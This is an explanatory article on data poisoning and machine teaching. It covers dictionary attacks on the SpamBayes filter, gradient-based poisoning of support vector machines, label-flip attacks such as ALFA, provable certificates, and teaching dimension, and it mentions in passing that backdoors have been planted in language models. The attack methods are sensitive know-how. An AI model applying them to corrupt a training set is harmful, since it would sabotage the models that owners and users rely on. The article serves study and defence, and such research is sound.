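# Training-Set Poisoning and Machine Teaching

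## How training data can be attacked: terms and an early example

Data poisoning, also called a training-set attack, means adding, altering or relabelling training data so that a learning algorithm produces a model that suits the attacker. The algorithm, or learner, turns a set of examples into a model, and it usually cannot check who supplied the examples or why. People who train models often gather examples from places where strangers can write, such as inboxes, public websites and chat logs. Microsoft meant its chatbot Tay to learn language from the people who talked to it, but Tay learned offensive statements. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), counts this as a case of poisoning in practice.

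Machine teaching is the study of how to choose the best training set to lead a known learner to a given target model. A teacher and a poisoner therefore work on much the same problem, and differ mainly in whose interests the target model serves.

### Poisoning a spam filter

The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. That attack targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, an open-source email filter that had then been downloaded over 700,000 times. The filter is simple enough that a reader can work through the damage by hand.

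SpamBayes sorts mail into spam, "ham" (legitimate mail) and "unsure". It splits each message into tokens, mostly words, and gives every token a score between 0 and 1. Let $s(w)$ be the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word $w$, and $h(w)$ the share of ham messages that do. The raw score is

$$\frac{s(w)}{s(w) + h(w)},$$

which is close to 1 for a word found almost only in spam and close to 0 for one found almost only in ham. The filter then pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a default value. For a new message it takes up to 150 of the most telling tokens and pools their scores into one number, using a standard statistical method for combining independent tests. A message with a pooled score of up to 0.15 counts as ham, one above 0.9 as spam, and anything between as unsure.

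Nelson and colleagues imagined an organisation that trains the filter on everyone's incoming mail and retrains it every week or so. Anyone who can send the organisation an email can then contribute to the training set. They assumed that the attacker could write anything in the message body but had little control over the headers and none over the label, since all attack mail enters the training set as spam. The spam label suits the attacker, who fills the message with a huge number of words that people use in ordinary correspondence. Once the filter has trained on the message, it treats each of those words as a sign of spam, and legitimate mail starts to disappear from the inbox. This helps a spammer if the user gets fed up and switches the filter off, or a dishonest contractor if a rival's bid never arrives.

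In a made-up training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, a word that occurs in 20 of the ham and one of the spam has a raw score of 0.05. Adding 101 attack messages that contain the word raises its score to 0.83. For a common word, one that occurs in 500 ham and 50 spam messages, the score rises only from 0.09 to 0.23. Most of the distinct words in a mailbox are rare, which is probably a large part of why so few attack messages are enough.

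The attackers took their word lists from an English dictionary (98,568 words, from the spelling checker Aspell) or from the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of Usenet newsgroup postings, which also includes slang and common misspellings. When the attacker controlled 1% of a 10,000-message training set, the Usenet list caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, repeated the experiment on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% contamination, and reported the results separately for each filter verdict. They also included an "optimal" attack containing every possible token, which no real attacker could send, to show the upper limit of the attack's effect.

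| Attack | Ham marked as ham | Ham marked unsure | Ham marked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet word list | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat more impressive than it is, because the attack messages are very long. Nelson and colleagues report that at 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contains 6.4 times as many tokens as the original data set, so by word count the attacker wrote most of the training data. A poisoning budget, the limit on how much the attacker may change, always needs a unit, and budgets in different units can be hard to compare.

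The researchers also tried a narrower attack, aimed at a single future message whose words the attacker can partly guess. In the 2010 experiments, at 1% contamination, the attack mostly failed when the attacker guessed a tenth of the words, and 78% of the target messages were still classified as ham. When the attacker guessed half the words, that figure fell to about 6%.

The group proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. The defender trains the filter with and without each candidate message, compares the two versions on a quiz set of mail with known labels, and discards the message if it clearly makes the filter worse. This caught every dictionary message, and the filter again recognised 95% of ham. The defence caught only 7% to 25% of the narrow attack's messages, depending on how much the attacker had guessed. That attack targets one future email, and the quiz set may contain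 nothing like it. Barreno and colleagues' unoptimised version also made training about a hundred times slower.

### What the learner minimises

Nelson and colleagues' attacker hardly had to calculate anything, because adding words to an attack message never weakens the attack. In SpamBayes, an added word doesn't change the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. With most other learners, a new training example changes how much all the others count, so the attacker has to work out the result.

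To do so one needs a description of what the learner computes. A training set $D$ is a list of examples $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, where $x_i$ is a list of numbers describing an item (word counts, say, or pixel values) and $y_i$ is its label, here $+1$ or $-1$. A model has adjustable parameters $\theta$. A loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ is a number that measures how badly the model does on one example. What one would like is a low average loss on future data, but nobody has the future data, so the learner minimises the loss on the training set instead, usually with an extra term that penalises complicated models:

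$$\hat\theta(D) = \arg\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\rho(\theta).$$

This is regularised empirical risk minimisation, where $\rho$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its strength. SpamBayes fits the pattern too, with the pull towards a default score acting as the penalty. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the method relies on training data and future data coming from the same distribution, and a poisoner makes that assumption false.

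A larger $\lambda$ makes the model depend less on the data, so Barreno, Nelson and colleagues suggested regularisation as a defence in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). But they noted that it reduces the influence of legitimate data as well as the attacker's.

Two losses for linear classifiers come up constantly. A linear classifier computes $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and predicts its sign, so $y f(x)$ is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the classifier's confidence. The hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$, is zero once $y f(x)$ reaches 1. The logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$, keeps shrinking as $y f(x)$ grows but never reaches zero, so every example still has a slight influence on the model.

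The linear support vector machine, or SVM, combines the hinge loss with a penalty of half the squared length of $w$. It separates the two classes with a boundary that runs down the middle of a strip called the margin. The strip is $2/\lVert w \rVert$ wide, so penalising a long $w$ favours a wide strip. Training points can fall inside the strip or on the wrong side of the boundary, but they add to the hinge loss. The points that lie on the edge of the margin or violate it are the support vectors, and they alone determine the model. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, call the remaining examples reserve points; deleting any of them and retraining would leave the boundary unchanged.

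For well-behaved constrained problems, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions let us recognise the best $\theta$ without trying all the others. They attach a weight to each constraint and require four things at the optimum: the solution obeys all the constraints; no weight on an inequality constraint is negative; a constraint with room to spare has weight zero; and the slope of the objective balances the weighted slopes of the constraints. In the SVM, each training point gets a weight between zero and a cap $C$, which equals $1/\lambda$ in the notation above. Reserve points have weight zero, points on the edge of the margin have a weight in between, and points that violate the margin have the full $C$. The weights in each class add up to the same total. The vector $w$ is the sum of the training points, each multiplied by its weight and its label.

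An attacker can exploit that sum because the cap limits a poisoned point's weight but not its distance from the origin. A distant point with weight $C$ contributes more to $w$ than a near one.

The attacker's own problem has the learner's problem inside it. Write $\mathcal{B}(D)$ for all the training sets the attacker could produce from $D$ within the budget, and $R_A(\theta)$ for the attacker risk, meaning how far a model is from what the attacker wants. The attacker then solves

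$$\min_{D' \in \mathcal{B}(D)} R_A\big(\hat\theta(D')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta(D') = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y) \in D'} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \lambda\,\rho(\theta).$$

This is a bilevel problem, in which the outer problem is to choose the data and the inner problem is to train on it. If the attacker only wants a bad classifier, $R_A$ is the negative loss on clean data. A teacher can use the same formula with $R_A$ set to the distance from the target model.

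Solving the nested problem directly takes a lot of computation, because the attacker must run the full training process to evaluate each candidate data set. The usual workaround, according to *Wild Patterns* (2017), an earlier survey of attacks on machine learning, is to replace the inner minimisation with its equilibrium conditions. For an SVM these are the KKT conditions, and because the training problem is convex (it has no false optima), any solution that satisfies them is what the learner would have produced. This turns the two nested problems into one with extra equations. The outer objective generally remains non-convex, so a method that improves the solution step by step can get stuck at a local optimum.

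### What an attacker may want, do and know

The terms for classifying attacks come largely from a 2006 paper by Barreno and colleagues and its fuller 2010 version. They mainly distinguish "causative" attacks, which influence training, from "exploratory" attacks, which probe the finished model for weaknesses without affecting training. Only causative attacks are poisoning. Rewording a spam message until it gets past the filter, for example, is exploratory.

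They added two further axes. An attack may aim at one particular input or at a broad class of them, and it may let harmful items through (a violation of integrity) or block harmless ones (a violation of availability). Both SpamBayes attacks violate availability. The 2010 paper illustrates an integrity attack with a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first gets the filter to train on a harmless message made of the same words, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words are present would treat the two messages as identical.

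Later authors mostly classify attacks by goal. In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker wants the model to make more errors on ordinary inputs. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to change the model's answer on particular inputs, such as one email or one photograph. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, the attacker might add a small patch to some training images and label them all "speed limit", so that the model classifies any sign with that patch as a speed limit sign. NIST credits the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017 work on image classifiers, and researchers have since planted triggers in language models. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a backdoor attack also requires someone to put the trigger into the input when the model is in use.

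Attacks with different goals also differ in how easily a defender can detect them. A successful indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, which ordinary testing will show. A targeted attack or a backdoor can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, so testing the model on a clean test set may not reveal it.

Attackers also vary in what they can change. Some can only insert new items, some can alter existing ones, and some can change only the labels, which is called label flipping. In a clean-label attack, every altered or added item still has a correct label. This restriction is realistic wherever someone other than the attacker assigns the labels. NIST's example is malware detection, where anyone can upload a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software or some other outside process labels it. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes was clean-label by this definition,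 since its messages really were spam. Most later work uses the term for subtler attacks, usually ones that change images too slightly for a person to see. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, applies the same divisions, by goal and by control over labels, to today's large models.

Published attacks tend to favour the attacker most in how much knowledge they assume. An attacker with full knowledge has the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) describes two weaker positions. An attacker who knows the algorithm but not the data may collect a substitute data set from a similar source, while one who knows the data but not the algorithm may develop the attack on a substitute learner. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) still listed attacks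 with limited knowledge of the data set among the field's open problems.

The spam attackers were near the low-knowledge end of this scale. NIST classifies their attack as full-knowledge, which fits badly because the Aspell version requires little more than knowing that the victim reads English. The Usenet word list was in effect a substitute data set for mail the attacker had never seen. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues instead let their attacker see the SVM's actual training set. They conceded that this is generally unrealistic, but argued that it gives a worst-case estimate and that a real attacker could draw a substitute set from the same distribution.

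## The 2012 attack on support vector machines

An attacker who can see the training set must decide where to put a new example so that it does the most damage. Suppose the data have one feature, with negatives at −3 and −1 and positives at 1 and 3. A hard-margin SVM, which allows no margin violations, puts the boundary midway between the closest pair of opposite labels, at 0. If the attacker adds a point at 0.8 and labels it negative, the closest pair becomes 0.8 and 1, and the boundary moves to 0.9. The SVM will then misclassify every future positive between 0 and 0.9.

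A hard-margin SVM has no solution if the attacker puts the point beyond 1, because no boundary separates the classes. The soft-margin SVM described earlier always has a solution. With its cap on the weights set to $C = 1$, the point at 0.8 does slightly more damage than before, moving the boundary to 1. The points at 0.8 and 1 both violate the margin and have the maximum weight of 1. Those at −1 and 3 lie on the edges of the margin with a weight of 0.075 each, and the point at −3 has weight zero.

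### Finding the worst position

Biggio and colleagues worked out how to search for the worst position when the data have many features. Their attacker picks a label $y_c$ for the new point, keeps it fixed, and varies only the position $x_c$. To measure the damage, the attacker draws a separate validation set of $m$ examples and maximises the total hinge loss on it:

$$L(x_c) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\big),$$

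where $f_{x_c}$ is the classifier that the SVM produces from the training set plus the new point. Counting errors would be more direct, but the count stays flat and then jumps as the point moves, so it gives no direction to follow.

An attacker with two features could retrain the SVM for every position on a grid, but an image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 features. What the attacker needs is the slope of $L$, and the KKT conditions supply it. Write $\alpha_i$ for the weight of training point $i$, $K(x_i, x_j)$ for the inner product of two inputs, and $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j)$. The classifier is

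$$f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j y_j K(x_j, x) + b,$$

and the quantity $g_i = y_i f(x_i) - 1$ tells us on which side of its margin edge a point lies. Its sign separates the three groups of training points described earlier.

| Group | Where the point lies | $g_i$ | Weight $\alpha_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve points | Beyond the margin, correctly classified | positive | 0 |
| Margin points | Exactly on the edge | 0 | between 0 and $C$ |
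| Error points | Inside the margin or on the wrong side | negative | $C$ |

Suppose the attacker moves $x_c$ by a tiny amount. Reserve points keep their weight of zero and error points stay at the cap. Only the weights of the margin points and the offset $b$ can respond. They have to respond in such a way that the margin points stay exactly on the edge and the two classes' weights still add up to the same total. As long as no point changes group, the solution therefore moves smoothly, and its rate of change comes from a set of linear equations. With $s$ standing for the margin points, $\alpha_c$ for the weight of the inserted point, and $\partial$ for the derivative with respect to one coordinate of $x_c$, the equations are

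$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & y_s^\top \\ y_s & Q_{ss} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \partial b \\ \partial \alpha_s \end{bmatrix} = -\,\alpha_c \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ \partial Q_{sc} \end{bmatrix}.$$

The system has as many equations as unknowns. The matrix on the left is the same for all 784 coordinates, so the attacker inverts it only once per step.

In the four-point example, the margin points are −1 and 3. Solving the equations shows that moving the poisoned point from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the weight of each margin point from 0.075 to 0.1 but leaves the boundary at 1. The attacker is on a plateau because, in one dimension, one margin point from each class fixes the boundary. With more features, the boundary can tilt unless there are more margin points than features.

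The slope of the attacker's objective follows by the product rule:

$$\partial L = -\sum_{k:\, g_k < 0} \big( \alpha_c\, \partial Q_{kc} + Q_{ks}\, \partial \alpha_s + y_k\, \partial b \big).$$

The sum runs over the validation points that already have some loss. Its first term is the inserted point's own pull on the prediction for point $k$, and the other two terms are the readjustment of the margin points and the offset. (The formula printed in the 2012 paper lacks the leading minus sign, which the definition of $L$ requires.)

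The attack starts by copying a real example of the class under attack and giving the copy the opposite label. It then retrains the SVM, computes the slope of the validation loss, moves the point a short distance uphill, and repeats this until the loss hardly grows. Each retraining takes little compute because an incremental method that Cauwenberghs and Poggio published in 2001 updates the previous solution instead of starting afresh. The steps have a small, fixed length because a long step may push some training point into another group, and finding the longest safe step is hard.

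The search also depends on where the inserted point starts. If the point becomes a reserve point, then $\alpha_c = 0$, every term in the slope is zero, and the search stops. In the example, a negative point at −2 would change nothing.

### Curved boundaries

An SVM can also draw curved boundaries. It does so by replacing the ordinary inner product with a kernel, a function $K$ that equals an inner product after some mapping of the inputs into a richer feature space. A straight boundary in that space may be curved in the original one. The derivation above carries over unchanged, because the position of the inserted point enters it only through the derivatives of $K$:

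| Kernel | $K(x_i, x_c)$ | Derivative with respect to $x_c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $x_i \cdot x_c$ | $x_i$ |
| Polynomial | $(x_i \cdot x_c + R)^d$ | $d\,(x_i \cdot x_c + R)^{d-1} x_i$ |
| Radial basis function (RBF) | $e^{-\gamma \lVert x_i - x_c \rVert^2}$ | $2\gamma\, K(x_i, x_c)(x_i - x_c)$ |

The 2012 method improved on previous attacks against nonlinear kernel methods by adjusting the input itself. The earlier attacks could construct the attack point only in the feature space, but an attacker has to submit an actual image or email, and usually has no practical way of finding one that maps to the desired point.

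The choice of kernel also determines whether the attacker needs a limit on distance. With a linear kernel, the inner product grows without bound as the point moves away, so the search would never end. Biggio and his co-authors therefore stopped it when the point got too far from the training data. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) builds the limit into the problem by setting a minimum and maximum value for each feature, and the attack moves any point that leaves this box back to its surface. The RBF kernel never exceeds 1 and shrinks with distance, so a distant point has almost no direct effect on predictions elsewhere.

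### Two clouds of points and three pairs of digits

Biggio and colleagues first tried the attack on two-dimensional data, where they could plot how the loss varied with the attack point's position. They sampled 25 training points and 500 validation points per class from two Gaussian clouds centred at −1.5 and 1.5 on the horizontal axis, with variance 0.6 in each direction. They made the plot by training an SVM with the attack point at each position in a square around the data. With the linear kernel, the attack moved the point to a corner of the permitted box. With the RBF kernel, it stopped at a local maximum of the hinge loss. That position also produced the most classification errors of any in the square, so the hinge loss was evidently a good proxy for the error rate here.

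The main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and three tasks: telling 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. The features were the 784 pixel values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the SVM was linear with $C = 1$. Each run used 100 training and 500 validation images. In the runs shown in the paper, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run began with an ordinary digit under the wrong label, so the error at the first step is the effect of one random label flip. Changing the image's pixel values from there raised the error much more than the flip alone.

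The changes to the poisoned images also make some visual sense. The attack straightened the lower part of the 7 until the digit resembled a 1, made the bottom of the 9 rounder, like that of an 8, and added a ring of noise around the outer edge of the 4 that made it look more like a 0.

The single-image result is a favourable case, however. Biggio and colleagues explained in 2014 that they had run each of these attacks five times from different starting points and kept the best result. This is legitimate as a worst case, since an attacker with full knowledge could do the same, but one attempt typically achieves less. In a second experiment, they inserted several points one after another, without restarts, and averaged the results over many random training sets. The inserted points then had to make up at least 4–6% of the training data to reach the same 15–20% error. Results varied a lot between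 runs, which the researchers put down to the small training and validation sets.

### Larger data sets and less knowledge

A hundred images is a very small training set when each has 784 pixels. With far fewer training points than features, the margin points can never fix the boundary completely, so one new image can tilt it. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) criticised earlier evaluations for using heavily reduced data sets like this one and not comparing competing attacks. They ran four newer attacks on several benchmarks, with poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean data and no defence. The best attack raised a linear SVM's error by less than 4 percentage points on both MNIST 1 versus 7 and 6 versus 9, by about 9 points on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish images, and by over 30 points on the Enron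 spam data.

The four attacks did about equally well on any given data set, which suggests that the data matter more than the details of the search. Suya and colleagues proved for Gaussian classes, and supported with bounds for other distributions, that three properties determine how much an attacker can achieve, all measured along the direction of the classifier's weight vector. Poisoning is hard when the classes are far apart, each class has little spread, and the permitted poisoned points cover only a short range. A low error rate on clean data does not guarantee resistance to poisoning. The Enron data were still highly vulnerable after the researchers removed the 3% of messages nearest the boundary.

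So the 2012 figures for digits don't carry over to large digit sets, but the Enron result shows that poisoning can still badly degrade a linear SVM trained on a full benchmark. Judging the risk to a particular application seems to require looking at its data.

The 2012 attack also assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of the system under attack. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, a 2018 review of the assumptions behind published attacks, noted that the SVM attack requires the attacker to know every feature, and that its experiments did not test whether the poisoned points work against a different model. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) reports such tests on digit and face recognition, in which points computed on one learner, the substitute (an SVM, logistic regression or ridge regression), were added to the training data of another, the target. The attack transferred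 best when the gradients computed on the substitute pointed in much the same direction as the target's. According to the survey by Cinà and colleagues, attackers do better with a substitute about as complex as the target, and those who know only some of the features can still succeed, though less well.

The 2012 attack also assumes that the attacker chooses the label of the inserted point. This assumption is harder to remove, and Biggio and colleagues called it an important practical limitation. If people label the data, the attacker has to produce an input that they will label wrongly. An image halfway between a 7 and a 1 might work, but a spam message that must pass for legitimate mail needs more care. For email, the attacker must also turn the optimised list of numbers back into a message. The wrong label may also expose the point. Laishram and Phoha (2016), in *Curie*, found that these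 poisoned points blend in with the rest of the data until a filter compares their labels with those of their neighbours.

The search may miss the most damaging attack because it climbs to a local maximum and chooses multiple points one at a time instead of together. The reported damage is therefore a lower bound on what a full-knowledge attacker could do in the same setting, and a failed attack doesn't prove that a data set is safe.

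### Changing only the labels

Some attackers can't add or alter inputs but can mislabel them, such as users who report mail as spam and crowdworkers who label data. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov studied this case in 2011 in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, using rules of thumb to choose which labels to flip. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, formulated it as a bilevel problem in which the attacker selects the flips, within a budget, so that the SVM trained on the resulting data has the highest possible loss on test data.

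The attacker now chooses from a finite list, but there are more than $7 \times 10^{30}$ ways to flip 20 labels out of 300. The researchers tried checking them all for comparison, but gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation.

Their approximate method, called ALFA, looks for a set of flipped labels on which the original classifier has a high loss and the retrained classifier a low one. If the SVM ends up agreeing with labels that used to be badly wrong, it has probably moved a long way. ALFA keeps two copies of every training example, one with each label, and gives each copy a number $q_i$ between 0 and 1 for how far it is in use. With $\xi_i$ for the copy's loss under the original classifier and $\epsilon_i$ for its loss under the new one, it minimises

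$$\gamma \sum_{i=1}^{2n} q_i\,(\epsilon_i - \xi_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the balance between the losses and the penalty. It does this by alternating between two easy problems. With the $q_i$ fixed, it trains an SVM on the weighted copies; with the SVM fixed, choosing the $q_i$ is a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly. After five to ten rounds the numbers settle, and ALFA flips the labels whose wrong copies have the largest $q_i$. For 300 examples this took about three seconds.

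Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with three simpler ways of choosing which 20 labels to flip in an artificial two-dimensional training set of 100 points: at random, from the points nearest the boundary, and from those furthest from it. The table gives the error on test data.

| Data and SVM | No flips | Random | Nearest | Furthest | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight pattern, linear | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
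| Straight pattern, RBF | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Curved pattern, linear | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Curved pattern, RBF | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

Twenty random labeling mistakes barely affected the linear SVM on the straight pattern, while twenty deliberately chosen ones raised its error twelvefold. Testing a learner with random label noise can therefore make it look much safer than it is.

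The researchers then measured, on ten real data sets, what share of the labels each strategy had to flip to raise the SVM's error to 50%, no better than guessing. For linear SVMs trained on 200 examples, ALFA needed between 17% and 44%. The crude furthest-first rule did slightly better than ALFA on four of the ten, so the optimisation helped little there. It helped much more against RBF kernels, where ALFA beat the other strategies on every data set and needed only 2% to 22%. The researchers attribute this to the RBF kernel spreading the examples thinly over a space with infinitely many dimensions, which gives each label more influence on the boundary around it.

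Smaller training sets also made the attack easier against RBF SVMs. On the `covtype` data set, ALFA could reduce an RBF SVM to guessing by flipping 1.4% of the labels when there were 100 examples, but had to flip 3.9% when there were 300. On `seismic`, the share rose from 4.3% to 9.6%. For linear SVMs, the share stayed roughly constant as the training set grew.

The two groups later worked together on *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022; first published in a journal in 2015), which compared four attacks on training sets of 500 examples. One of them reuses the 2012 derivation almost unchanged. It lets the labels take any value in a range instead of just +1 and −1, computes how the margin points respond to a small change in a label, and uses gradient ascent, turning the largest label changes into actual flips as it proceeds. With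 20% of the labels flipped, all four attacks raised the error to nearly 50%, while the simple strategies raised it barely to 30%.

Earlier theoretical work had recommended bounded kernels such as the RBF as protection against corrupted data, but the study found that they don't help against label flips. A bounded kernel limits what an attacker can gain by moving a point far away, and flipping labels doesn't move any points. Label flips may even distort a flexible boundary more easily than a rigid one.

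A defence proposed in the 2011 paper failed for a related reason. It corrected the kernel values for the expected effect of wrong labels, assuming that every label was equally likely to be wrong, independently of the others. Xiao and colleagues found that the corrected SVM resisted random flips, but ALFA still degraded it greatly. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) introduces a different method, FLORAL, in which the defender trains on labels that a simulated attacker has already poisoned.

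### Minimum numbers of flips

Since 2024, several groups have tried to find or bound the true worst case for label flips. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies the smallest number of flips that could change the classifier's answer on one chosen test point. It proves that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist. The paper instead computes lower and upper bounds. It gets the lower bound by splitting the training set into small parts, finding the exact minimum for each part, and adding the results.

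In one of their examples, relabelling two images out of thousands is enough that there is a linear classifier that fits the altered labels and classifies a handwritten 0 as a 4. Their attacker doesn't know the victim's loss function or training procedure, so the victim might still end up with a different classifier.

For an SVM with a known kernel and a known $C$, it is sometimes possible to prove that poisoning cannot change a prediction. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) gave a certificate, a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction, for attackers who alter the inputs. It relaxes the problem, so it may fail to certify predictions that are safe. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, obtained an exact answer for label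 flips. They replaced the SVM's training with its KKT conditions, as the 2015 framework had done for other attacks, and rewrote the products of unknowns as linear constraints with some binary variables. A standard solver can then find the global optimum, but only for a few hundred labelled examples.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, found a much faster exact method for SVMs with a small $C$, which they applied to image sets as large as MNIST and CIFAR-10. A small $C$ helps because every training point can then end up at the cap, whatever its label. For an SVM without an offset, the prediction for an input $t$ becomes

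$$f(t) = C \sum_i y_i\, K(x_i, t),$$

and flipping one label changes only that label's own term. The attacker's best choice is to flip the largest terms that support the current prediction, and counting how many it takes to change the sign gives the exact minimum. With a larger $C$ some points lie on the margin and readjust after every flip, and the exact calculation again requires the slow solver.

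## Machine teaching: the smallest training set that produces a chosen model

Many bad models would satisfy an attacker who only wants an SVM to fail. But an attacker who wants a particular model, such as a spam filter that lets through one company's advertisements, has the same problem as a machine teacher. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) describes this problem as the inverse of machine learning, because the teacher starts with the model and has to find a training set, preferably a small one, that produces it.

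As Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) point out in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, a teacher who already has the target model may still need a training set, because examples are often the only way to put the model into the learner. A geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock teaches students by showing them rocks. A poisoner can send mail to a spam filter but can't edit its parameters. The overview compares teaching to sending a coded message, with the learner as a fixed decoder and the teacher looking for the shortest code word that decodes to the target. Sometimes the teacher can't write the model down. Someone who wants a program to pull certain facts out of web pages may recognise every correct answer but be unable to state the rule.

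### Two examples instead of a thousand

Suppose the items are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is negative below some threshold $\theta^*$ and positive at or above it. The learner returns any threshold that fits all its training data. Neighbouring items in a random sample of $n$ are about $1/n$ apart, so the learner can locate the threshold only to within about $1/n$. It therefore needs about 1,000 random items to reduce its error to 0.001.

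An active learner, which chooses the items and asks for their labels, can do much better. It asks about the middle of the interval, discards the half that can't contain the threshold, and repeats. Ten questions narrow the interval to 1/1024 of its length.

A teacher who knows $\theta^*$ needs two items, a negative one just below the threshold and a positive one just above it, at most 0.001 apart. Any threshold that fits both items is within 0.001 of $\theta^*$. For an error of one in a million, the random learner needs about a million items and the active learner needs 20, but the teacher still needs two.

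Goldman and Kearns turned this count into a general measure in 1995. Their learner keeps every hypothesis in some class $\mathcal{H}$ that is consistent with the data, and teaching succeeds when only the target is left. The teaching dimension of a hypothesis is the size of the smallest training set that achieves this, and the teaching dimension of the class is that of its hardest member:

$$\mathrm{TD}(\mathcal{H}) = \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \min \{\, |D| : h \text{ is the only member of } \mathcal{H} \text{ consistent with } D \,\}.$$

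Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, illustrate the teaching dimension with the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and the eleven thresholds that each divide them differently. To teach the threshold 9, the teacher shows that 8 is negative and 9 is positive. The two extreme thresholds need only one example each, because if 10 is labeled negative, for instance, every other number must be negative too. The class has teaching dimension 2, the most examples that any of its thresholds needs.

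A single hard-to-teach hypothesis can make the number very large. Take $m$ items and a class of $m+1$ concepts, where a concept is the set of items labeled positive. The class has one concept for each single item, plus the empty concept, which labels every item negative. One positive example teaches any single-item concept, but the empty concept takes all $m$ negative examples, because the learner can't rule out the single-item concept for an item it hasn't seen.

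The VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the usual measure of how rich a class is. It is the largest number of items that the class can label in every possible way, and it largely governs how many random examples a learner needs. A class that is easy to learn from random examples may be hard to teach. The class just described has a VC dimension of only 1, because no concept makes two items positive, but its teaching dimension is $m$. The reverse can also happen. Suppose a class contains all $2^k$ labellings of $k$ items, and each labelling has its own extra item that is positive only in that labelling. One example then teaches any concept, but the VC dimension is $k$.

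### Teaching a learner that optimises

Goldman and Kearns's teaching dimension is infinite for thresholds on the real line, because infinitely many thresholds fit between any two numbers and no finite training set can leave only one. A hard-margin SVM, however, returns the single threshold midway between the closest items with opposite labels, so two oppositely labeled items at equal distances on either side of the target threshold $\theta^*$ are enough to teach it exactly.

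The same method works in any number of dimensions. The teacher picks two points that are mirror images across the target hyperplane and gives them opposite labels. The widest-margin boundary between them is then the target hyperplane. For images of 784 pixels, the VC dimension of hyperplanes is 785, but the teacher still needs only two images.

What works for one learner may not work for another. Suppose the teacher wants to convey the line $y = \theta^* x$. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared error and nothing else, recovers it from any one point on the line except the origin. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\theta^2$, and from a single example $(x, y)$ it returns

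$$\hat\theta = \frac{xy}{x^2 + \lambda}.$$

With the true label $y = \theta^* x$, the learner returns a slope that is too small, so the teacher has to raise the label to $\theta^* x + \lambda\theta^*/x$. If $\theta^* = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the true label at $x = 1$ is 2, and the learner returns a slope of 1. A label of 4 gives the correct slope. At $x = 10$, the label only has to rise from 20 to 20.2.

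A teacher who doesn't know $\lambda$ can't compute this shift, so no finite training set will guarantee the exact slope. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such a teacher could give the learner a few examples, ask for a prediction, and estimate $\lambda$ from the answer.

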